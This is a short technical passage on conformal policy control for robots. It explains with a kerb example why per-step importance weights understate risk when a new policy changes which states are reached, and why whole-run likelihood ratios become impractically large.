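The weights in conformal policy control correct for how often a policy takes each action in a given context. Prinster and colleagues assume that the distribution of contexts stays the same and advise recalibrating if it shifts. Guo and colleagues assume that contexts are independent, so the context probabilities cancel out of the weights. Both assumptions can be reasonable for patients or users who arrive one after another, but a robot's next context depends on its last action.

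Suppose the shortcut leads past kerbs, where the robot fails 20% of the time whichever policy brought it there. Kerbs make up 1% of the states in the safe policy's records. The new policy takes the shortcut four times as often, so it meets kerbs in 4% of its states. Both policies choose the same action at a kerb, so the records from kerbs get a weight of 1. The estimated risk from kerbs therefore stays at 0.2%, although the true risk under the new policy is 0.8%.

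One could treat a whole deployment as a single action. Its likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios at every step, and the unknown transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. This also corrects for changes in which states the robot reaches, but the weights become very large. If the new policy is four times as likely to take each shortcut, a run with ten shortcuts gets a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, from those steps alone. A single such run could outweigh all the others, so a cap on the ratio for whole runs would keep the robot very close to its old policy.
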